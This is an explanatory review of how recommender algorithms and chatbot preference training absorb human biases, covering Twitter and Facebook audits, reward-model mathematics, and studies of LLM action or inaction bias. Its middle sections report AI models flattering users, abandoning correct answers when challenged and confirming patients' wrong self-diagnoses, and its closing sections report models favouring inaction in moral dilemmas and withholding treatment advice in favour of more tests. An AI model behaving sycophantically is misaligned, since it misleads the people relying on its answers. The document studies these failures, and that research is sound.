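*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users. As a baseline reflecting users' own choices of whom to follow, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

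The table gives the differences between the algorithm's selection and the chronological feed in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets vary.

| Participants' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship, political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
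| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for the revealed-preference assumption. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. Participants also liked its tweets slightly better overall, so engagement was some guide to what they liked. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. For political tweets, at least, the algorithm had learned to select ones that people reacted to but would rather not have seen.

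The audit describes Twitter's algorithm as it was in early 2023. Participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53 per cent were under 35, compared with 33 per cent) and more often Democrats. The chronological feed also partly reflects the algorithm's influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. If the algorithm had already led them to follow angrier accounts, the comparison would understate its effect.

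### Quick and deliberate choices on Facebook

If impulsive choices are the problem, algorithms trained on quick decisions should be more biased than those trained on slow ones. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this for the tendency to favour one's own social group. They asked 981 people to choose four films from recommendations by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested their race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a fast clock that counted milliseconds.

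Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the person recommending it belonged to their own group, and hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

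A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less well. Participants preferred their own group by 0.8 points when unhurried and 0.5 when hurried, neither statistically significant. Yet the recommenders trained on their data ranked own-group films 1.9 and 3.3 places higher, respectively. Agan and colleagues argue that algorithms average out the noise in individual choices, and so expose and magnify a bias that is hard to see in the choices. That can happen, as when a network trained on judgements that were 53 per cent sad gave 65 per cent sad. But ranking can also magnify a chance difference in the training data, and here the hurried condition produced the larger gap in rankings even though participants' own preference was smaller in that condition.

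Agan and colleagues next examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users said they think more carefully about whom to add. For the News Feed audit, 662 American users shared their screens and looked at the first 60 posts in their feed, rating how much they wanted to see each one that came from a person. Among posts that users equally wanted to see, those from friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no such difference in People You May Know and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 places.

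They found a similar pattern among 200 users in India, where they defined groups by religion. News Feed ranked own-group posts 1.11 places higher. They detected no difference in the friend suggestions, although the smaller sample means there could still be a gap of 0.8 places.

Users may have hidden a preference for their own group when they rated the posts. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know what the study was about, and that the same dishonesty should have affected the results for friend suggestions. The second argument is weaker than it seems, because participants rated how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted to add them, and so had less reason to answer dishonestly. The two algorithms also differ in many ways besides how quickly people choose, so the Facebook results fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of speed.

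The American data also suggest how bias accumulates. Friends from the user's own group wrote 44.7 per cent of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten that News Feed showed them, and 59.9 per cent of the ten they had most recently reacted to or commented on. The last figure comes from only 104 users. If News Feed learns from those reactions, its next ranking will be based on data that favours the user's own group more than the current ranking does.

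### Ranking by stated preference

A platform could instead rank items by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that participant had rated. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based one.

Surveys are too expensive to cover every item, so Agan and colleagues propose that the platform ask a sample of users how much they want to see various items. The platform then identifies the kinds of content for which ratings and clicks diverge, and corrects the ranking of all similar items. In the example of the reader and her articles, the ratings would show that she values the two kinds equally. The platform could then raise the corrected count for challenging articles from 200 to 300, which inverse propensity weighting alone could not do.

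How a platform asks users what they want seems to matter as much as whether it asks. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48 per cent of the time and a baseline feed 29 per cent of the time, with no preference in the remaining cases. Participants who filled in a structured form preferred their feed 33 per cent of the time and the baseline 28 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

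*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults build their own news feeds. Their selections overlapped less with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly generated feeds did. If engagement were just a noisy measure of what these people wanted, the overlap should have been greater than chance.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared two versions of their own Twitter feed, one in the platform's order and the other re-ranked by a value they considered important, and judged which contained more of that value. The comparison tests whether people can recognise the re-ranking, but doesn't test whether it makes them better off.

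### Biases in what people say they want

Stated preferences can be biased too. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, ranking tweets by stated preference instead of engagement made the feed less partisan, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Participants' stated preferences favoured their own side more than the engagement-based feed did, unlike those of the reader in the invented example, who clicked on agreeable tweets but wished for challenging ones.

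This is the opposite of what Agan and colleagues expect, since in their theory slow, deliberate answers should favour one's own group less. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly a considered preference, unlike some other kinds of group bias. They also note that the simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them.

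The news-curation study supports that possibility. Its participants said they wanted politically diverse views, and the feeds they built exposed them to opposing views about as much as the engagement-maximising feed did. They assembled a whole feed, whereas Milli's participants judged one tweet at a time. Someone can sincerely want a varied feed and still reject each hostile tweet that would make it varied.

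People may also state the preferences they would like to have. Morewedge and colleagues describe Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. The researchers treat the lists as evidence of what people think they should watch, and the streaming as evidence of what they want at the moment. But a person who chooses a comedy after a hard day may not be making a mistake, and a recommender that offered only the watch list could serve that person badly. Morewedge and colleagues add that people often cannot explain their own preferences. They reject replacing behaviour entirely with stated preferences, and recommend combining the two and using disagreements between them to find out where behaviour is misleading.

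A ranking can also take into account how hostile or toxic a post is. Milli and colleagues tried a version of their stated-preference feed that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility towards the reader's opponents. It greatly reduced such hostility and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side. Northwestern University (2026) reports a larger experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed, which they had designed, reduced exposure to toxic content while people continued to enjoy the platform. It built in the researchers' judgement of which posts deserve less attention, and users who disagree with that judgement could reasonably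 call it a bias too.

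## Which rater biases reach language models through preference data?

A company that trains a chatbot can pay raters to compare answers and can tell them what to look for, whereas a recommender learns from clicks that people made for their own reasons. The raters' biases still enter the model, because a reward model learns any consistent tendency in their choices as part of what makes an answer good.

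### How a shared bias becomes part of the reward

Write r for an answer's true quality, and b for whatever else about the answer attracts raters, such as agreement with the user. With β fixed at 1, their choices follow

P(A chosen over B) = logistic((r(A) + b(A)) − (r(B) + b(B))).

As comparisons accumulate, the fitted reward converges on r + b, because those scores make the recorded choices most probable. Nothing in the choices separates r from b. Only differences between answers matter, so if raters dislike every answer to a question by the same amount, the dislike cancels out and does no harm.

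RLHF then trains the language model to earn high scores. The best possible result under the KL term has a simple form. For any two outputs,

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(reward gap/τ).

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, the starting model gives each half the time, and raters pick the more agreeable one 55 per cent of the time. That corresponds to a b of 0.2. With τ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and the model gives the agreeable answer 88 per cent of the time. With τ at 0.05, it does so 98 per cent of the time. If the agreeable answer were worse by 0.1, the model would still give it 73 per cent of the time with τ at 0.1. Real training stops short of the optimum the formula assumes, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

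*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises a formal analysis of the same process by Shapira and colleagues. Whether a model drifts towards agreement depends on how agreement and reward vary together across the starting model's outputs. To a first approximation, the model agrees more after training if its agreeing outputs receive higher rewards on average than its other outputs.

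### Sycophancy as confirmation bias at one remove

A model trained on the choices of raters with confirmation bias can learn to confirm its users' beliefs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the first systematic evidence linking raters' choices to this behaviour.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) first tested five assistants, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, on four tasks. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution when the user claimed to like it, and colder feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user questioned correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. Llama 2 was affected most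 and GPT-4 least. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a famous poem, although each could name the right poet when asked.

Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause there. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

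P(A chosen over B) = logistic(w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₂₃φ₂₃)

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature in raters' choices. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. Even a 6-point effect corresponds to a b of about 0.24, slightly more than in the invented example that ended at 88 per cent.

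Results were more mixed when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against a real reward model, the one used for Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because the reward model also favoured many other features. They also tried best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The answers selected this way were less truthful than those selected by a second version of the reward model, prompted with a user who explicitly asks for the truth, so the original did not reward truthfulness as much as it could have.

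In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

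Later models still soften their judgements for the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the writers of posts were in the wrong. When the models replied directly to the writer, they tended to withhold or tone down negative verdicts they had given in an independent evaluation.

### How much agreement do raters reward?

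A measure that counts agreement with a user who is right as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as a fault only where the user's claim called for correction. A language model classified each claim, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Its labels for inappropriate agreement matched human labels on about 92 per cent of 299 examples and 93 per cent of a further 99.

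The researchers applied this grader to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid crowdworkers played the part of users. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, and the researchers converted these choices into pairs.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
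|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for validation is weak, but much of that weakness comes from ties, where both answers were equally agreeable. When the answers differed, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and about 52 per cent of the time in the third. If agreeableness alone caused the 59 per cent figure, b would be about 0.36, which optimisation could turn into a strong tendency. However, the comparison does not control for other qualities, and the more agreeable answer may often have won because it was also more accurate.

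What matters more is whether raters reward agreement when the user is wrong.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for agreement mostly shrinks or reverses when a moral claim is invalid. This supports the researchers' view that raters often reward agreement for good reasons. Chatbot Arena fits that view less well, because its preference for agreement on invalid moral claims, at 23.4 points, is the largest gap in the researchers' main breakdown. Its voters may have cared more about being told they were right because they were real users, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were only acting as users. The gap in Chatbot Arena also rose from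 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

The three datasets differ in their questions and answers as well as their raters, so the comparison cannot prove that a personal stake in the conversation causes the difference. That explanation is consistent with OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings, which also come from real users.

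Even accurate raters could teach a model to agree with users too often. Suppose users are right in 80 per cent of the training conversations, and raters always prefer the correct answer. Answers that agree with the user will then win 80 per cent of comparisons against answers that disagree. If agreement is easier for the reward model to detect than correctness, it will reward agreement, and the language model will learn to agree with users even when they are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend checking how many valid and invalid claims a dataset contains before training on it.

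Sycophancy can come from human raters, but also from language models that developers use as judges, with written instructions on what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make such a judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

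Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, without any training. It raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. A developer could therefore remove every biased label and still have an assistant that agrees too readily when given a profile of the user.

### Patients with a wrong self-diagnosis

Sycophancy can be especially harmful in medicine, because a patient may ask a chatbot to confirm a wrong diagnosis. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated such patients with 1,273 multiple-choice cases from the United States medical licensing examination. A language model played the patient for three rounds of conversation, and then the model under test chose one of four answers. In the neutral version, the patient described the case fully and evenly. In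 the biased version, the patient believed a wrong answer and emphasised the evidence for it without omitting the evidence against it.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral patient | Accuracy, biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
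| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing when the patient was biased. Of its errors, 81 per cent matched the patient's belief, so it endorsed the wrong self-diagnosis in about 61 per cent of all consultations. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the least affected of the six main models on this measure, with 46.7 per cent of its errors matching the patient's belief.

Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the one-third that would match by chance, since each case had three wrong answers. That baseline is probably too low, because they chose the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's opinion, and it would attract more than a third of errors even from a model that ignored the patient. The fall in accuracy is better evidence because it compares each model with itself. The small fall for o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, also suggests that the biased conversations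 still contained enough information for a correct answer.

Telling models to look out for patient bias helped some and hurt others. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. A better approach was to have one model talk to the patient and then have o1-mini read the transcript and decide. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy with biased patients from 25.0 to 63.7 per cent but did not improve GPT-4o's.

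All the models in this study were old by the time it appeared, so its figures do not describe current ones. The simulated patients were also unusually stubborn. Zuo and colleagues measured how models respond to a biased user in conversation and did not trace the errors to training data. They do point out that if such patients rate the chatbot's replies, they may reward the ones that confirm their mistake, and a developer who trains on those ratings would make the next model more likely to confirm such mistakes.

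### Typicality bias

Raters may also prefer an answer because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They connect it with findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. They propose this bias as a cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same output every time. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time.

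They measure how typical a text is by its probability under a model that has learned only to continue ordinary text. Write π_ref(y) for the probability of output y under the starting model. The bias then adds a term to the reward:

reward(y) = r(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where α sets how strongly raters favour familiar text. For two equally good outputs A and B, the reward gap is α times the logarithm of π_ref(A)/π_ref(B). That ratio is simply the old odds. Putting the gap into the formula for the new odds gives

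new odds = old odds × (old odds)^(α/τ) = (old odds)^(1 + α/τ).

If the outputs differ in quality, the new odds also contain the factor e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ). Over all outputs, the trained model's probabilities are therefore proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/τ) × e^(r(y)/τ).

Without the bias, α is zero and training does not change the odds between equally good outputs. With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, training raises those odds to the sixth power. If the starting model told one of two equally good jokes 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, its odds were 1.5. The trained model's odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, which is a split of about 92:8. Three equally good jokes with starting shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent would end up at about 95, 4 and 0.4 per cent.

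*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The study selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. It then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer received the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in typicality, measured as average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under a pretrained model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to receive the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

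These estimates support the existence of the bias, but they can't be put directly into the formula, because it uses the log-probability of a whole answer and the regression used an average per token. Two answers of 100 tokens each with starting odds of 60:40 differ by only about 0.004 in average log-probability per token. With an α of 0.57 and a τ of 0.1, the split would move to about 61:39. If one answer were more predictable by 0.3 per token, the same α and τ would multiply its odds by about 5.5. The example that ends at 92:8 therefore illustrates the mechanism, but the usual strength of the effect remains uncertain.

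It is also unclear how much of mode collapse comes from raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which diversity persisted through supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers, but fell when preference training began. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that in some model families diversity falls most during supervised fine-tuning, and that some models give answers that are too varied. Repetitive training examples are another cause. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

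Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, and report that this increases diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For jokes, their diversity score was 30.0 for a single joke, 58.8 for a list of five and 62.5 for a list with probabilities. The corresponding scores for poems were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. Adding probabilities to the list therefore raised diversity by about 6 per cent for jokes and about 20 per cent for poems. The method's success is weak evidence about the cause of mode collapse, because the same prompt could also help if repetitive examples had caused it.

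### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no settled preference. They distinguish three cases. A rater with a non-attitude has no opinion and answers only because the task requires it. A rater with a constructed preference forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form a different one tomorrow. A rater with a genuine preference gives much the same answer over time and under different wordings.

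One proposal is to exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions when people form their preferences as they answer, and train on genuine preferences. Under this proposal, mistakes in carrying out the task, such as not reading the answer, are a separate problem that calls for a better task or better screening.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets in which the same person had scored similar items on a 100-point scale. PRISM contains scores for chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. They used a program to find pairs of similar prompts by comparing their wording numerically, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9 per cent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 35.7 per cent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

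The median annotator's rate in PRISM was 56.4 per cent, far above the overall rate of 19.9 per cent. If both figures cover the same people, annotators with many similar pairs must have been much more consistent than those with few, and the median is probably based on only a few pairs per person.

One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to an equivalent request worded differently. Of 44 cases in which PRISM annotators gave conflicting scores to identical exchanges, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in carrying out the task and 1 as a genuine but still unsettled preference. They classified the cases largely by content. An unstable score for a greeting, for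 example, counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. The proportions therefore depend heavily on how the categories are defined.

Inconsistency also affected the overall results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as less harmful. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. According to their abstract, filtering also shifted the mean rating by more than 13 points out of 100, but in the results section 13.19 points is the difference between the more and less consistent annotators. If the two halves contributed equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the mean by only about 6.6 points.

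The researchers interpret the pattern as a systematic bias towards permissive judgements. The rating scale could produce part of it, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent by 15 points than one who uses the middle of the scale. Random answers can also shift the average when careful annotators' ratings are near the end of the scale. If careful annotators rate a dangerous prompt at 90 and an equal number answer at random, averaging 50, the overall average is 70. When annotators choose between two answers, by contrast, random responses pull the result towards an even split, which shrinks the reward gap without reversing it. A reward model could allow for this with a lower β.

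Ghafouri and colleagues argue against attributing annotators' inconsistency to inattention, since people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. They also argue against relying on existing statistical models of annotator error, because a single model of error would blur the difference between a response with no information about values and one that depends on the wording of the question. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

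Consistency checks would not remove the biases behind sycophancy or mode collapse. A rater who always prefers the flattering answer is consistent, as is an intensive-care consultant who grades every patient too severely. The checks also miss annotators who interpret the instructions differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while judging different qualities.

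### The rater's state

A rater's judgement may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained stress may prefer different answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. Their paper presents five predictions, an audit design and a plan for a pilot study, but no data on whether the effect exists.

They make the reward depend on the rater's state s:

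P(A chosen over B in state s) = logistic(r(A, s) − r(B, s)).

The reward model learns from the average of these probabilities across the raters' states. Suppose rested raters choose a comforting answer over an equally good neutral answer 50 per cent of the time, and strained raters choose it 70 per cent of the time. If strained raters supply 40 per cent of the labels, raters will choose the comforting answer in 58 per cent of comparisons on average. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not bring that average closer to 50 per cent, even if the raters judge independently.

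It is plausible that people who compare chatbot answers suffer psychological strain, but there is little direct evidence. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who label harmful content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the same workers may do both kinds of task, or that comparing answers may itself expose them to distressing material. Testing either idea would require records of what each rater had seen and how long they had worked, and preference datasets usually lack these records.

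### When an apparent bias is a real taste

Calling a tendency a bias assumes that it leads raters away from what they or the developer want, but familiar text can be better. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that improbable text is often defective, and cites evidence that making a model's word choices more random increases incoherence more than novelty. The HelpSteer pairs had equal ratings for correctness, but the more typical answer may have been clearer or better organised. Part of the estimated α would then belong in r, and removing it would make the answers worse. Pairs matched on clarity as well as correctness would give a better estimate.

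A rater's preference for agreement is harder to call an error. Someone who votes for a sympathetic reply after a quarrel may know that it is one-sided and want it anyway. Whether that vote is an error depends, as with Dr Lind's diagnoses, on what the developer wants the label to measure. The vote is good evidence of what comforted the voter, but not of who was right in the quarrel.

Even raters' sincere preferences can lead to a result that nobody wants. Raters usually compare single answers, so they cannot express a wish for variety across many conversations. If they find the joke about the mugged coffee funnier than each alternative, an accurate reward model will score it highest. With a small τ, the language model will then tell that joke almost every time, including to people who have already heard it.

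## Do language models lean towards action or inaction, and where does the leaning come from?

Language models lean in both directions, depending on the task. They have favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas and stepping in when giving advice about students. In cancer care, some models commit to a treatment too early and others keep asking for more information. Researchers disagree about where these leanings come from. Some experiments point to pretraining, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text, and others to the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

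### Inaction in moral dilemmas

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The people and models judged 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's. Examples in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) include whether to allow medically assisted suicide, report unethical practices or save water in a drought.

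In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting might help more people. They did so whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so reluctance to break rules cannot explain the whole preference. In the collective action problems, however, the models endorsed altruistic choices such as donating money more often than people did, so they did not avoid costly action everywhere.

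A second experiment, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The omission bias remained, and the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. People's choices depended much less on the wording.

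A tendency to say "no" can look like omission bias if a study uses only one wording. Write A₁ for how often a model recommends acting when "yes" means acting, and A₂ for how often it does so when "no" means acting. If the two tendencies simply add up, then

overall tendency to act = (A₁ + A₂)/2

lean towards "no" = (A₂ − A₁)/2.

Suppose A₁ is 20 per cent and A₂ is 60 per cent. The model then recommends acting 40 per cent of the time on average and leans towards "no" by 20 points. A study that used only the first wording would report that the model favours inaction 80 per cent of the time, rather than the 60 per cent average over both wordings.

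A third experiment used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". The models again showed both biases and the human participants showed neither, so the models were not simply copying the judgements of people like these participants. People show omission bias elsewhere, as in Ritov and Baron's vaccination study, but the models' general preference for "no" has no obvious human counterpart in these experiments.

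Small changes in presentation can alter such results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings of this kind could not be upheld. Cheung and colleagues used several wordings and three sets of dilemmas, so the omission bias they found is harder to dismiss as an effect of wording. But the four models they tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

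### Intervention in student support

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) found that GPT-4o, one of the models that favoured inaction in the moral dilemmas, leaned towards action when advising on students. The study used the records of 800 students from a public online-learning dataset and tested recommendations at four points in their courses. The options were no action, a call from a tutor, a reminder, extra material and a reduced workload.

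On day 56, a reference rule called for action for 29.9 per cent of students and no action for the other 70.1 per cent. GPT-4o recommended action for 73 per cent, 43 points more than the rule. A university with 10,000 students that followed this advice would make about 4,300 extra contacts in each round. Atkinson calls the 43 points a false-positive rate, but they are a share of all students. Among only the students for whom the rule called for no action, GPT-4o recommended action for at least 61 per cent.

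Part of this could come from the list of options. Four of the five are interventions, so a program that picked one at random would intervene for 80 per cent of students. A fairer test would have the model decide first whether to intervene, and then how.

The reference rule is also a questionable standard. Atkinson wrote it for the study, and it uses each student's final result, which no adviser knows on day 56. Suppose ten students each have a 30 per cent chance of failing, and the rule calls for contacting only those who later fail. If an adviser contacted all ten, about seven of the contacts would count as needless under the rule. But if a contact prevents a failure, contacting all ten would still be right as long as a failure does more than 2.3 times the harm of a needless contact. GPT-4o clearly intervened more often than the rule called for, but this comparison cannot show whether it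 intervened more often than was good for the students.

Atkinson also trained two smaller models on the rule's labels, and they showed almost no lean relative to the rule, as we would expect from models that learn the rule they are tested against. GPT-4o had received neither the rule nor any examples of its use. When Atkinson added a prompt warning against over-intervention, the system intervened too little. A simple warning is therefore not enough to set the model's threshold correctly, though a prompt with the rule or some worked examples might have done better.

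Atkinson works for Verificate, a company in Sydney, and designed the system being tested, so independent replication would be particularly useful. Atkinson also found that a language model used as an automated judge tended to score fluent recommendations for action above a correct but terse "no action". If developers used such a judge to supply preference data, the trained model could learn to recommend action because those answers are longer and better explained.

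Differences between the tasks could explain why GPT-4o leaned in opposite directions. Omission bias concerns harm caused by acting. Sending a student a reminder does very little harm, whereas the actions in moral dilemmas often hurt somebody. A chatbot that has learned to sound helpful and avoid endorsing harm would send the reminder and reject the harmful act. Neither study tested this explanation, but the results show that a single measure of "action bias" would describe GPT-4o badly.

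### Treatment and testing in cancer care

In medicine, the line between action and inaction is harder to draw. A model that recommends another scan holds off on treatment but also adds a procedure. Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a study at a hospital in Mainz. They gave the records of 17 cancer patients to two small models running on an ordinary laptop. A tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on each patient's treatment, made its own recommendations before seeing the models' answers.

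For seven of the 17 patients, the model gpt-oss-20b gave no clear treatment recommendation and suggested more examinations instead. For 16 patients, the other model, gemma-3-12b, agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure or relieve symptoms. Buhr and colleagues also cite Lechien and colleagues' earlier study of 20 patients, in which ChatGPT-4 suggested significantly more examinations than doctors had.

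Extra examinations can be worthwhile. For one patient, gemma-3-12b pointed out an incidental finding on a scan that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its recommendation. The board's members judged gpt-oss-20b's answers potentially hazardous in 17 per cent of ratings, against 27 per cent for gemma-3-12b's, even though gpt-oss-20b was the model that kept recommending examinations. When the models gave wrong advice on additional treatment after surgery, they sometimes recommended too little and sometimes too much. Seventeen patients are too few to show whether either model has a consistent lean.

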